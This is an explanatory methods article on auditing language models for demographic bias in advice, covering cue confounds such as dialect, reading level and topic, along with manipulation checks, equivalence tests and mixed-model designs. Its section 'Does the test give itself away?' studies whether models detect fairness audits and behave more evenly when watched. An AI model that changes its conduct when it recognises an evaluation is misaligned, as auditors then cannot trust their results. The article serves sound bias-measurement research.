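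### Reading level

Tonneau and colleagues therefore examined the wording using the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which uses sentence and word length to estimate the US school grade needed to understand a text. The type of cue accounted for 45 per cent of the variation in reading level between prompts. Translation into AAVE lowered the reading level by 0.65 grades on average, while a conversation history raised it by about five.

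A regression then compared versions of the same question, using reading level, the race the cue was meant to signal and the race the model guessed as predictors. Reading level significantly predicted the answer in all nine cells, and guessed race did so in seven. In those seven, guessed race had a larger effect than intended race.

The attribute formula shows what this could do to a comparison. For Llama's legal advice, each additional grade went with 2.3 percentage points fewer "yes" answers. By that estimate, the lower reading level of the AAVE prompts would raise the rate of "yes" answers by

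−0.65 × −2.3 ≈ 1.5 points,

and a history that raised the reading level by 5.1 grades would lower it by nearly 12 points. For OLMo 2 the relationship had the opposite sign, at 3.7 points more "yes" answers per grade, so the same change in wording would push the two models' answers in opposite directions.

Reading level can help explain why a name test and a dialect test disagree, but it is unlikely to explain a gap between two names. Messages signed "Emily" and "Lakisha" have nearly the same reading level because only the signature differs.

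The regression is also weak evidence that reading level is the cause. Conversation histories are longer, more polite and much more positive in tone than a bare question, largely because they include the chatbot's earlier replies, and the coefficient for reading level could reflect any of these differences. With millions of answers, even a tiny effect is statistically significant, and GPT-5.2's legal advice changed by only 0.17 points per grade. For Llama, the regression explained less than 5 per cent of the variation in answers. When Tonneau and colleagues also controlled for length, vocabulary, sentence structure, sentiment and politeness, guessed race remained a reliable predictor in only four cells. They also warn that reading-level tools rely on standard English and may underestimate the complexity of AAVE.

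### The missing counterpart to AAVE

The dialect test differs from the others in its comparison group, too. In a name test, both the Black and the white user have an added line that introduces the name. Whatever the line does by itself cancels out:

(Black name − no cue) − (white name − no cue) = Black name − white name.

Tonneau and colleagues compared the AAVE questions with the originals in standard English, so the effect of rewriting the question does not cancel out here, and the dialect gap includes all of it. They explain that a dialect marked as white would have introduced region or class as a confound, and that Llama and OLMo 2 guessed "white" for nearly every question without a cue. But GPT-5.2 usually guessed "unknown", which fits the earlier point that standard English indicates little about race.

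Those default guesses are also some evidence about the assumed user, one of the things a recipient might resemble. If Llama assumes a white user and helps users more when they fit that assumption, white names should have had an advantage. The gaps between names were close to zero, which counts against a strong preference of that kind, though only for answers of a single word or number.

### Stating race in the message or outside it

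Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, tested more models and tasks, but not dialect, and found similar inconsistency. They put names and explicit labels either in the user's message or in the system prompt, which normally holds the developer's instructions. They also used conversation histories written by real people and by a language model. Seven models gave more than 10.5 million responses to 1,666 questions about advice, medical claims, personal disputes and political writing.

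Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers given under different cues, not the shifts from a no-cue answer. Their correlations ranged from 0.91 to 0.96, higher than the figures in the first table, but such correlations can be high even if two cues have unrelated effects on borderline questions. If one symptom obviously needs a doctor and another obviously doesn't, the model will answer differently about them under every cue, which is enough to produce a high correlation.

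The study compared groups in 24 combinations, each pairing a task with gender, race or age. Names in the system prompt produced significant differences between groups in only one combination, while explicit labels in the user's message did so in 20. Conversation histories from real people produced differences in nine, and at least one other cue produced exactly the same differences in only two of those nine. The histories often led to higher scores for Black users than for white users, but the explicit labels had the opposite effect on two of the tasks.

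Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model may treat a user's statement of race as a request to take it into account. In a helping test, that implied request would be another attribute correlated with the cue. If the tenant writes "I am a Black woman" before asking about her deposit, a model might reasonably add advice on housing law in case she suspects discrimination.

The histories used five conversations to represent each group, and the researchers did not control their topics, so one unusual topic could make a whole group seem different.

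### Prompt length

In the experiment by Tonneau and colleagues, a name or label adds six or seven words to the average question, translation into AAVE barely changes its length, and a conversation history adds 140 to 246 words. Length alone could therefore affect the comparison between cues, and also the comparison between groups if one group's histories are longer.

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) provides the strongest evidence that length matters. Five models performed 13.9 to 85 per cent worse on mathematics, coding and question answering as their inputs grew, even when they could retrieve all the relevant information. But the tests used long inputs, and a few hundred words is very little for a modern model.

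Smaller additions seem to matter mainly because of their content. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) added paragraphs to several rounds of questions about images. Neutral paragraphs left the two tested models' accuracy close to 100 per cent, while a single persuasive paragraph of the same length reduced it much more. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026), irrelevant text made little difference to several models' answers to questions about Korean spelling. But two other models were sensitive to the kind of text, and English passages hurt their performance most.

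None of these studies measured advice or help, but they suggest that the content of a short conversation history is a bigger concern for an experimenter than its length. A control with neutral text of equal length would test this directly.

### What the earlier conversation was about

Both large comparisons of cues drew on questions from *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025). Kearney and colleagues wanted a more natural signal of identity than a name or an artificial dialect, so they placed each of 8,011 real conversations before their questions. The conversations came from 1,396 people who had reported their own demographic characteristics. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B then answered the questions as if the person in the conversation had asked them.

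Both models recommended lower salaries to non-white users than to white users, although the largest average difference was just over $400. In some areas of advice, answers to more than half the questions differed significantly between Black and white users or between women and men. Kearney and colleagues concluded that the models were highly sensitive to signs of identity in people's writing.

The figure of more than half may partly reflect how the questions were chosen and tested. The medical and legal questions were those about which each model was most uncertain, so small influences had a good chance of changing the answer. Each question was also tested at the 5 per cent level, so chance alone would flag about one in twenty. Nearly all the Black people in the data were from Africa, a different population from the one that Lakisha or AAVE suggests. This is another reason to expect different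 results from cues that supposedly signal the same group.

Most importantly, the researchers controlled for whether people were asked to discuss their values, discuss something controversial or choose freely, but not for the topic they chose. Someone who has just asked about finding work and someone planning a luxury holiday differ in more than writing style.

In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) largely repeated the experiment with three other models and added 26,521 conversations from a second collection. Where salary recommendations differed significantly, the gap between the most distinct groups averaged $342.20 and never exceeded $882.70. In the other areas of advice, the average gaps ranged from 0.66 to 2.22 percentage points. But salary recommendations for two individual conversations could differ by up to $20,000.

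Comparing $342 with $20,000 makes the group seem to matter less than it does, because $342 is an average and $20,000 comes from the most extreme pair among thousands of conversations. Comparing typical pairs is fairer. For the original collection of conversations, Neplenbroek and colleagues calculated how much Gemma 3 12B's average salary recommendations differed between two users, depending on whether they shared a group and a topic.

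| Users | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same group | $1,483 | $1,677 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Two users who share a topic and a group still get recommendations $1,483 apart on average. Changing the topic adds $173 to $194 to that difference, while changing the group adds only $4 to $25. Most of the variation must come from something else, perhaps details that the 22 broad topics in this collection did not capture.

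Topic was a much better predictor in the second collection, which had 560 specific opening prompts. A regression that included topic, demographics, emotion, politeness, length and reading ease accounted for 77.5 per cent of the variation in Llama 3.1's salary recommendations, and the topics were the strongest predictors. Conversations about luxury travel went with higher recommended salaries, and conversations about tight budgets or job hunting with lower ones. The organisers had assigned the opening prompt at random in about three quarters of the conversations, so topic could not simply reflect the kind of person who chose it. This is good evidence that the subject of a conversation changes later advice.

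When people choose their own topics, the effect of the topic can look like a response to their identity. Younger people in the original collection talked about job hunting more often, and job-hunting conversations led to lower salary recommendations. This helps explain why younger users got slightly lower recommendations, even if the model didn't infer their age. Similarly, some of what Kearney and colleagues attributed to the way people talk may have come from their topics.

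But topic is only part of the explanation, since adding it to the regressions reduced the influence of the demographic characteristics by only about 15 per cent. The topic categories may have been too broad to account for more of it. The models may also respond to features of people's writing without recognising the group, as OLMo 2 seemed to do with AAVE.

Topic is a particular problem in a helping test because it can change how much help a user seems to need. Talking about luxuries made the models less likely to tell users they qualified for government benefits, and talking about a job search made them more likely. If Lakisha's request follows a chat about credit-card debt and Emily's follows one about hotels in Florence, a model that responds only to need could help Lakisha more.

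### What agreement between cues can show

Suppose researchers run the tenant test with two lists of names, and Black-named tenants get 3 points less help with both lists. The second result shows that the first did not depend on a few unusual names. It doesn't show that either list measures similarity, because the Black names on both lists could make the tenant seem less competent by the same amount.

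Such agreement can be misleading, as the three name lists used by Tonneau and colleagues show. The white names on one list include Yitzchok and Aoife, while those on another include Bill and Ashley. The Black names range from Mamadou to Jamal to Hattie. These names should suggest people of different ages, religions and birthplaces, yet the shifts correlated at about 0.99 between lists, and also between Black and white names. The simplest explanation is that most of the shift came from the added line giving the user's name and from the shared no-cue answers, rather than from anything the names suggested about the person.

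Agreement between different types of cue is better evidence of an effect of race itself than agreement between similar cues, because different types share fewer correlated attributes. It still isn't conclusive, since a Black name and a message in AAVE can both make the tenant seem less educated, and that alone could produce the same gap.

Two cues for the same group can give opposite results even when the effect of race is constant. Suppose that a model always gives Black recipients 2 points less help, but the other attributes of a name add 1 point and those of AAVE add 5. The name test will show a gap of −1 and the dialect test a gap of +3, and the confounds alone produce the reversal. Tonneau and colleagues argue from reversals between cues that apparent effects of race are better understood as responses to particular signals than as responses to a category. Their reversals show that a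 single cue can't be trusted to reveal the effect of the category, but they don't rule out such an effect. Averaging the two cues in the example would give +1, which also has the wrong sign, so researchers should report each cue separately, as Tonneau and colleagues recommend.

These experiments, like the one with résumés, did not vary the helper's identity. Even a gap that stayed the same across names, labels, dialect and conversation histories would therefore only be an effect of the recipients' group, not of their similarity to the helper.

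## What can a manipulation check show?

A manipulation check measures how a cue changed the perceiver's impression of the recipient. In the tenant test, the experimenter could show a model the message signed Lakisha Washington and ask what race the tenant is, or how urgently she needs help. The answers estimate the Δaₖ terms in the attribute formula, which can't be determined by comparing help alone.

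Many studies report only one kind of check, but a test of recipient similarity needs three.

| Check | Question about the recipient | Result the experimenter needs |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Which group does the cue suggest? | The intended group |
| Perceived similarity | How much does the recipient resemble the helper in the named respect? | A clear difference between the cues |
| Correlated attributes | How needy, well off and competent does the recipient seem? | No difference large enough to matter |

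A cue can pass the recognition check and fail the other two. A model may correctly identify Lakisha as a Black woman, rate her as at least as similar to itself as Emily, and also guess that she is poorer. Similarity would then not explain any gap in the help the two receive.

### Recognising the name

In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) had eight AI platforms rate three invented résumés using 18 names chosen to sound Black, Hispanic or white. As a manipulation check, Webster asked each model to infer the gender and ethnicity of every name, and all of them classified the names as intended.

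Webster took this to show only that the models had registered the cue. The evidence that the names signal those groups came from published name frequencies. Webster also warned that names signal more than race, including social status, regional origin and when a family immigrated, and that any difference in ratings was a response to all of these together. So even with a perfect recognition check, the study could not attribute a gap to race alone, and an effect of race would not by itself show an effect of similarity.

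Checks with human raters can be just as narrow. For *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), raters read names from 198 completed prompts and said which race and gender most people would associate with each name. Their answers largely matched the intended groups, but the questions did not cover class, need or competence.

### Thirty names, ten people and four models

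*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) puts different names on otherwise identical job applications, loan requests and medical cases. It uses 30 names, five for each combination of three racial groups and two genders, including Emily Walsh and Lakisha Washington. Ten volunteers and four models from three vendors rated every name, and the ratings covered more than race and gender.

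| Reading of the names | Ten people | Four models |
|---|---|---|
| Race as intended | 100% of ratings | 100% of ratings |
| Gender | 97.3% of ratings as intended | Unanimous for 93% of names |
| Black-coded names read as lower status | 56% | 0% to 93%, depending on the model |
| White-coded names read as lower status | 0% | 0% |
| Hispanic-coded names read as foreign-born | 95% | 70% on Llama, 100% on Qwen |

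The models identified race perfectly but disagreed about status. The model that separated the groups most classified 93 per cent of the Black-coded names as lower status, while Qwen classified none of them that way. The same pair of names may therefore differ in both race and class for one model but only in race for another. If only the first model showed a gap in help, the cause could be how the models interpret the names rather than how they treat Black recipients.

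The human panel's ratings also contradicted Morla and colleagues' assumption that white names were the easiest to pronounce. That assumption would have ruled out ease of pronunciation as the reason white men's names received the lowest scores in the four hiring results that survived correction for multiple testing. But the volunteers gave white men's names an average of 4.54 for ease, compared with 4.78 for the other groups. When the researchers removed the names with the surname Schroeder, one of which was the hardest to pronounce, white men's names still scored lowest in three of the four results. The researchers consider this only weak evidence against the pronunciation explanation.

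Neither panel rated how needy or competent the person seemed, or how much the person resembled the helper. The panels therefore cover recognition and some correlated attributes, but not perceived similarity.

Asking about similarity is harder. If the helper has a persona, the experimenter can ask how alike the persona and the recipient are in background. If the helper has no persona, the question "How similar is this person to you?" has no clear meaning, even if the helper answers with a number.

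### Whose reading counts?

The tested model's interpretation of a cue matters most because that model reads the tenant's message. But using a model to validate cues that will then be used to test models is circular. Morla and colleagues point out that a model's ratings of names may reflect the same associations that their benchmark is meant to detect. A developer might also have trained a model not to guess people's class. That model could rate every name as equal in status, making the names appear matched, while an association between names and class still affected its advice.

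Qwen's zero is ambiguous for this reason. Qwen may not associate the names with class, or it may make the association without stating it. The form of the question can matter a lot, since GPT-5.4 Mini declined to infer status from Chilean surnames unless it was forced to guess. Adding other models to the panel helps less than it seems to, because they were trained on much of the same text.

Human raters provide evidence that doesn't depend on the model. If people agree that a name suggests a Black woman but a model doesn't make that association, the name is probably not the problem. People can also judge from experience how easy a name is to say, which no model can do.

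But human ratings can't show what a model infers. The human figure of 56 per cent would have been a badly wrong estimate for both Qwen and the model at 93 per cent. Ten volunteers recruited by the researchers are also too few and too unrepresentative to establish how Americans in general read these names.

### Asking without changing the answer

The timing of the question can affect the result. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2023) analyses this problem in surveys. One of its examples is an experiment in Kenya on whether people who feel insecure about their land respond more to a politician's speech promising action on land. Asking about land rights before the speech may put the subject on people's minds and change how they respond to the speech, but if the question comes afterwards, the speech may change their answers.

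Blackwell and colleagues showed that, without further assumptions, neither order reveals much about the difference between secure and insecure voters. Two studies they cite found that timing made little difference in practice, but Blackwell and colleagues regard the absence of a timing effect as an assumption to defend in each new experiment.

The same dilemma would arise in a helping test within a single conversation. A model that rates a tenant's need at 9 out of 10 before answering may write a more thorough answer because of the rating. If it writes the answer first, the answer may influence the rating.

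With a model, unlike with a person, the experimenter can send the same message in two fresh conversations, asking for help in one and for a rating in the other. The rating then can't affect the help. It may still differ from what the model inferred while helping, because a question about need directs the model to details it might otherwise have missed.

The model should also rate the tenant's full message, including the deadline and deposit, under every name in the test, because context may change how a name is perceived. Morla and colleagues had people and models rate names in isolation, and they acknowledge that a profile could change the ratings. Fuentes and Mueller found that stating a relevant occupation generally reduced the demographic differences in two small models' internal estimates of the user's expertise, but often increased them in a third.

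### Stated inferences and internal probes

A model's internal activity can contain information that its answers leave out. Researchers look for it with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict an attribute, such as the user's gender, from that activity. *Probing Latent Colombian Identity Inferences in Qwen2.5-7B with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes earlier probe studies in which models' demographic inferences differed from what the models stated.

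However, finding an attribute inside a model doesn't show that the attribute affects the model's behaviour. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), probes identified the gender suggested by a sign-off name with 71.7 per cent accuracy, although the name had no effect on the models' outputs. The probes distinguished wording associated with men from wording associated with women with 98.8 per cent accuracy, and this wording did affect the outputs.

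High accuracy may not show that the model inferred anything. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines a study that used probes to read users' attributes from Llama 2 conversations, and compares the probes with classifiers given only the text.

| Attribute | Probe of the model's activity | Classifier using only the text |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% |
| Education | 96% | 97% |
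| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 96% |

The words alone were enough to predict all four attributes almost as well as the probes did. The model may still represent these attributes of its user, but the probes' accuracy can't establish that. Similarly, a probe that separates messages signed Emily from messages signed Lakisha may be detecting only the difference between the two names.

Training a probe on one kind of text and applying it to another is more informative. An experimenter could train it on messages that state a high or low level of need, then apply it to copies of the tenant's message that differ only in the name. Fuentes and Mueller did something similar for competence, deriving their measure from statements of expertise and applying it to demographic labels.

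They also tested whether the measure affected decisions about job applicants. Shifting Gemma 2 2B's activity towards expertise raised its hiring rate from 49.6 to 74.6 per cent, and shifting it the other way lowered the rate to 24.8 per cent. In Llama 3 8B, however, rejected applicants often scored higher on internal expertise than accepted ones. The same procedure may therefore measure something different in another model, so researchers need to check a probe in each model before trusting it over the model's stated answers.

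### A non-significant difference is not equality

Suppose that the model rates the similar and dissimilar tenants' need, and the difference is not statistically significant. This does not show that the cue left apparent need unchanged, because a small or noisy check will often miss a real difference. If a nonsignificant result counted as a pass, small or noisy checks would be easier to pass than large, precise ones.

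An equivalence test requires evidence that any difference is small. The experimenter chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be harmless, then tests whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. At the usual 5 per cent level, the cue passes if the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin.

The attribute formula can supply the margin. Suppose that each extra point of rated need, on a scale from 0 to 10, adds 4 points of help. If the experimenter is willing to let need account for at most 1 point of help, the margin is

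1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 points of rated need.

The table shows two invented results for the similar tenant's rated need minus the dissimilar tenant's.

| Difference | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Significantly different? | Equivalent within ±0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | 0.15 | −0.49 to 0.09 | −0.45 to 0.05 | No | No |
| −0.10 | 0.04 | −0.18 to −0.02 | −0.17 to −0.03 | Yes | Yes |

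The upper result's 90 per cent interval extends to −0.45, which would correspond to 1.8 points of help, so it would be careless to report that result as "no difference in perceived need". The lower result shows a real difference in perceived need, but it is too small to matter for this purpose.

Reducing the standard error from 0.15 to 0.04 takes about 14 times as many independent ratings. To support a conclusion about names in general, those ratings would have to cover more than the same two names.

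Each attribute needs its own margin. If the margins allow need, class and competence to account for 1 point of help each, together they could account for 3 points.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) provide a real example in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, although they tested decisions rather than perceptions. Five models ranked job applications in groups of four. Black and white applicants differed by 0.03 rank positions (95 per cent interval −0.15 to 0.20). This was not significant, but the data were still compatible with a difference of 0.174 positions, well above the margin of 0.067, so the equivalence test failed.

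Vohra and Ravikiran then collected 12,000 more placements. The estimate fell to 0.008, and the largest difference consistent with the data fell to 0.052, which was low enough to pass. They disclose that they decided to collect the extra data after seeing the first estimate.

Ratings can also be equal because the question fails to measure need. Webster found that several models that seemed relatively unbiased could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience, so their even scores were not evidence of fairness. A model that rates everybody's need at 7 would pass any equivalence test, so the experimenter should confirm that the rating rises when the tenant has two days to leave instead of two months.

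### Controlling for what the model inferred

If the cue changes apparent need, the gap that remains after adding the model's need ratings to a regression may not be the effect of similarity, even if the ratings are perfectly accurate. Because the cue affects the ratings, recipients with different cues but equal ratings may also differ in some other way.

Suppose every tenant sends the same message, and half the names in each group suggest a younger person. The model explains how leases work to the younger tenants, which raises their help scores by 10 points. It also rates them as needier. Similarity lowers the need rating, but neither similarity nor the rating affects how much the model helps.

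| Tenant | Apparent age | Rated need | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissimilar | Older | 5 | 40 |
| Dissimilar | Younger | 6 | 50 |
| Similar | Older | 4 | 40 |
| Similar | Younger | 5 | 50 |

Both groups receive 45 points on average, so the simple comparison correctly shows no effect of similarity. But among tenants whose need the model rated at 5, the similar one gets 50 points and the dissimilar one gets 40. A regression that includes rated need would show a 10-point preference that doesn't exist, because it would compare a younger similar tenant with an older dissimilar one.

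Controlling for apparent age would solve the problem in this example, but only because we know age is the shared cause. Names differ in many ways that nobody has measured. Real ratings are also noisy, so controlling for them removes only part of the effect of need.

The experimenter can more safely estimate the effect of need on help by randomly varying the level of need stated in the message, as in the factorial test. They can then multiply that effect by the measured change in apparent need and subtract the result from the gap in help. This assumes that need inferred from a name affects help in the same way as stated need, which may not be true, but the assumption is at least explicit.

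### Does the test give itself away?

A model might recognise that a test is varying names and treat recipients more equally than it otherwise would. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had 14 models divide $10,000 among people who needed help with rent, medical bills or education. When the requests differed only in the names, the typical model split the money equally in every case that varied race. When the requests also described different situations, it split the money equally only 2 per cent of the time. The average gap between white and non-white recipients, ignoring its direction, rose from $36 to $121.

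Lukk suggests that the models may have detected the audit, but gives two other explanations: the prompts may simply have resembled bias tests in the training data, or the models may have split the money equally because people with identical needs should get equal amounts. Another reason for caution is that requests about different situations give a model grounds for unequal shares. This extra variation can increase an average that ignores the direction of the differences, even if the model doesn't consistently favour any group.

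To get direct evidence, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model, in a separate session, a request it had received earlier and asked what the request was for. In one version the model chose from a list of purposes that included a test of fairness, and in the other it answered in its own words.

| Original request | Chose "fairness test" from the list | Described a fairness or bias test unprompted |
|---|---|---|
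| Identical applications, names from four racial groups | 100% | 89% |
| Identical applications, different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 89% |
| Different applications, names from four racial groups | 70% | 2% |
| Different applications, names from one group | 74% | 5% |
| A single application | 10–96%, depending on the model | 0% |

Models can evidently recognise an audit, but here they recognised it from the repeated application rather than the race of the names. The list they chose from also included "fairness test", which probably explains why they picked it so often for groups of applications with no racial contrast. No model spontaneously described a single application as a bias test, which is a reason to send each request in a fresh conversation when testing helping.

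Evidence that the models recognized the test doesn't prove that they changed their decisions in response. They ranked otherwise identical applications equally whether the applicants differed in race or only in a hobby, so the ties don't show special caution about race. Disguising the test also didn't reveal a racial gap in the hiring rankings. This is evidence against a hidden penalty in this one task, but it is weak evidence about how models handle open requests for advice.

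There seems to be no direct evidence on whether famous audit names give a test away. Lakisha Washington may be a special case because the name appears in so many papers about discrimination. Vohra and Ravikiran took their names from a different list and did not compare well-known audit names with obscure ones. An experimenter could sign the same message with either Lakisha Washington or a name equally recognisable as Black that no published audit has used, and ask the model in a fresh conversation what the message was for. A difference in the answers would show that the name had revealed the test, and comparing the help given under each name would show whether this might matter, provided that the names also matched in apparent class and age.

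## How do matched cue sets and paraphrases separate similarity from the rest?

A matched cue set contains cues that differ in the target attribute but are equal on the correlated attributes that the experimenter has measured. For example, if a manipulation check shows that Lakisha Washington seems poorer than Emily Walsh, the experimenter can look for names that suggest similar wealth. Paraphrasing the same request in many ways shows how much the answers vary with wording when the recipient's identity stays the same.

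To build a matched cue set, researchers first need to choose which attribute to isolate. If the model has the persona of a Black woman from Chicago, for example, they could choose the recipient's race. Names that signal different races but are matched on class, age and familiarity can then isolate the effect of the recipient's apparent race. This covers only the recipient's side of a claim about similarity, which also depends on the persona's race.

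### Building the set

1. Collect several hundred full names, because most will drop out later.
2. Ask people to rate each name for race, class, age and familiarity. Get the same ratings from the tested model in separate conversations, and count each name's tokens.
3. Sort the names into four cells: Black and white names that seem well off, and Black and white names that seem badly off. Discard any name whose race many raters miss.
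4. Choose names from each cell so that age, familiarity and token count have similar averages and spreads in all four.
5. State the tenant's need and competence in the message, in the same words for everyone.
6. Write at least ten paraphrases of the message and send every paraphrase under every name.
7. Have new raters judge the final set, and test whether the remaining differences are small enough to ignore.

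New raters are necessary because choosing names by their ratings partly means choosing them by the errors in those ratings. Suppose the Black names in the pool average 4 on a seven-point class scale, the white names average 5, and a fifth of the variation within each group is error. If an experimenter keeps only names rated 4.5, the two sets have equal ratings. New raters would put the Black names at about 4.4 and the white names at about 4.6, because each set's average would move back towards that of its own group.

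Crossing race with class is more informative than matching at a single level of class. The table shows invented average help scores.

| | Seems badly off | Seems well off |
|---|---|---|
| Black name | 52 | 58 |
| White name | 54 | 60 |

Race makes a difference of 2 points here and class a difference of 6. If the list were unbalanced, so that three quarters of the Black names seemed badly off and three quarters of the white names seemed well off, the averages would be 53.5 and 58.5. The experimenter would then report a racial gap of 5 points, 3 of which come from class. The four cells also show whether the racial gap is the same for both classes.

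### Gender and class in Chilean names

For *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) built 118 profiles from Chilean names by crossing male and female first names, which also suggested class, with high-status and low-status surnames. A separate set of ten class-neutral names for each gender let them compare men and women without a difference in class. Three models received requests for practical advice in Spanish that were identical except for the user's name at the start.

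Most differences across the nine areas of advice were small and not significant. The clearest were in advice about employment, but they varied by model. GPT-4o mini's tone was 0.48 standard deviations more positive towards users with high-status names, while Qwen 2.5 7B's was 0.37 standard deviations more positive towards users with low-status names. Qwen 3.6 27B showed no significant difference in tone.

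Crossing gender with status revealed differences that a simpler list would have missed. GPT-4o mini wrote more complex sentences for high-status men than for low-status men, but sentence complexity did not differ significantly between the two groups of women. Another model, acting as a judge, rated GPT-4o mini's advice as more helpful for high-status women than for low-status women, but its ratings showed no such gap for men.

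These details need replication. Abeliuk and colleagues did not correct for multiple testing across all areas, models and measures together, and they focused on employment because its effects were the largest. The judge's helpfulness scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.42). The names also still combine several attributes. A surname such as Quispe suggests ethnicity as well as status, so the two classes may also differ in apparent ethnicity. Abeliuk and colleagues accept this because they think separating the attributes artificially would make the names less realistic.

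### What happens when the message states more facts?

Stating a fact in the message should stop the model from inferring it from the name. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found that such inferences can spoil an experiment that changes only one detail. They asked GPT-4o mini to play a shopper looking at one of 40 grocery products, and varied only the current price. When they had the model fill in other details, a higher current price led it to give a higher price for the shopper's last purchase, a higher price for a competing product and a later expiration date.

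In a real shop these things do go together, but Gui and Toubia wanted to know what would happen if only the price changed. In a survey of about 1,000 Americans, fewer people wanted a product as its price rose. The simulated shoppers' interest first rose with the price and then fell.

Gui and Toubia argue that the prompt was ambiguous. It could mean what a shopper does when an experimenter sets the price, or what a shopper does when the price happens to be that high. A model trained on ordinary text is likely to answer the second question. A message signed Lakisha is ambiguous in the same way. The experimenter wants to know how the model would treat the same tenant under another name, but the model may respond to the kind of tenant who tends to be named Lakisha.

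Adding facts to the prompt helped only up to a point. Describing the shopper's demographics made the simulated demand more realistic, but still not realistic enough. When the prompt for Coca-Cola also gave a competitor's price, the simulated shoppers, unlike real ones, always bought the cola if it cost the same or less and never if it cost more. In another test, Gui and Toubia increased the number of facts about each shopper from 14 to 30. The predictions became more accurate at first and then less accurate, perhaps because the model gave too much weight to facts that real shoppers would ignore.

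In a helping test, stating that the tenant has $40 left should reduce the influence of wealth inferred from the name. It may also lead the model to build its whole answer around money for every tenant, which would reduce any effect of the name. If the gap in help between the names disappears, experimenters can't tell from that alone which of these happened. They can check by replacing the statement about money with an equally prominent fact that has little to do with need, such as the layout of the flat. If that closes the gap just as well, apparent need was probably not the cause.

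Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model about the experiment, including that the price was random. This reduced GPT-4o mini's average error in predicting purchase rates from 0.532 to 0.397. But their model was predicting how other people would behave, whereas a helping test measures the model's own behaviour. Telling it that the names were random would reveal the audit.

### Names and paraphrases are samples

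An experimenter who tests Lakisha, Tamika and Latoya usually wants to draw a conclusion about Black names in general. Sending each name a thousand times gives a precise result for those three names, but doesn't show whether it holds for others. Likewise, repeating a few paraphrases or scenarios doesn't show how the model would respond if the tenant described the problem differently or if people asked for help with other problems.

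Treating such a sample as the whole population is called the fixed-effect fallacy. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) applies the idea to prompts and warns that leaving one source of variation out of an analysis can make the effects of other factors look larger than they are.

A mixed model avoids this by estimating the sources of variation separately:

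H = μ + βG + u_name + v_paraphrase + w_scenario + ε.

H is the help score for one answer and μ is the average score for the reference group. G is 0 for that group and 1 for the other, so β is the gap between the groups. β is a fixed effect because the experimenter wants to know its value. The random effects u, v and w are how far a particular name, paraphrase and scenario, respectively, move the score from the average, and the model estimates how much each varies. ε is the variation between repeated calls with the same message.

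The precision of β depends heavily on the number of names. If names vary with a standard deviation of σ_name and repeated calls with a standard deviation of σ_call, then with J names and N calls per group the standard error of the gap is

SE = √[2 × (σ²_name / J + σ²_call / N)].

Take a spread of 4 points between names, a spread of 20 points between calls and 3,000 calls per group. With three names per group,

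SE = √[2 × (16/3 + 400/3,000)] ≈ 3.3.

The table shows what happens when the same 3,000 calls are spread over more names.

| Names per group | Calls per name | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 300 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 100 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.8 |

An analysis that ignored the variation between names would give a standard error of 0.5 in every row. With three names per group, it would put a gap of 3 points almost six standard errors from zero, when the gap is actually less than one standard error from zero. Making ten times as many calls would lower the correct standard error only from 3.31 to 3.27.

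The formula has no terms for paraphrases and scenarios because every name appears with all of them, so their average effects cancel out. However, the gap may differ between scenarios. For example, a model might favour similar recipients when they risk losing a deposit but not when they have a noisy neighbour. If the gap's standard deviation across scenarios is 3 points, using five scenarios raises the standard error for 30 names from 1.2 to 1.8, while using twenty raises it only to 1.3. The mixed model therefore needs to let β vary between scenarios, and between paraphrases for the same reason.

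### Three names for each gender and origin

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed in name and university. The study used 36 names, three for each combination of two genders and six origins. GPT-4o generated the names, and Facchini did not check whether people or prediction tools associated them with the intended groups.

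In September 2025, GPT-4.1 invested more in founders with French names than in those with White American names, by 0.30 standard deviations. A year later, this difference had disappeared. Treating all 5,400 calls in each run as independent gave a p-value below 0.001 for the change, after correction for multiple testing. Grouping the calls by name, as Facchini did for the main conclusions, gave 0.131, because there were only six French names.

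Universities were easier to study because every name appeared with both elite and less prestigious ones. Each founder could be compared with a founder of the same name, so differences between names cancelled out. Founders from elite universities received more investment in all 16 runs. In a helping test, the same name can likewise appear with different stated deadlines, but apparent race usually can't change while the name stays the same, so the racial comparison needs more names.

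The number of names a test needs depends on how much results vary from name to name. Vohra and Ravikiran used 40 names in their tests of hiring, lending and medical triage, and combined each name with every application in the tests that presented one applicant at a time. Results varied by only 0.004 standard deviations between names, and leaving out any one name changed no main result by more than 0.02. With so little variation, 30 names would give barely more precise estimates than three. But these models returned a single number for a structured application, and names may matter more in open-ended advice. A pilot study with many names and a few calls per name would give a better estimate of this variation than a figure borrowed from another task.

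### A confound from uneven combinations

Vohra and Ravikiran introduced a confound by testing only some combinations of name and paraphrase when they checked whether rewording the instructions changed their hiring results. Experimenters may do this because sending every paraphrase under every name can seem wasteful.

Their schedule assigned names to applications in a regular rotation. The length of the rotation and the number of applications had a common factor, so each application kept getting the same subset of names. For example, if four applications take turns receiving names from a list that alternates between Black and white names, the first and third applications get only Black names.

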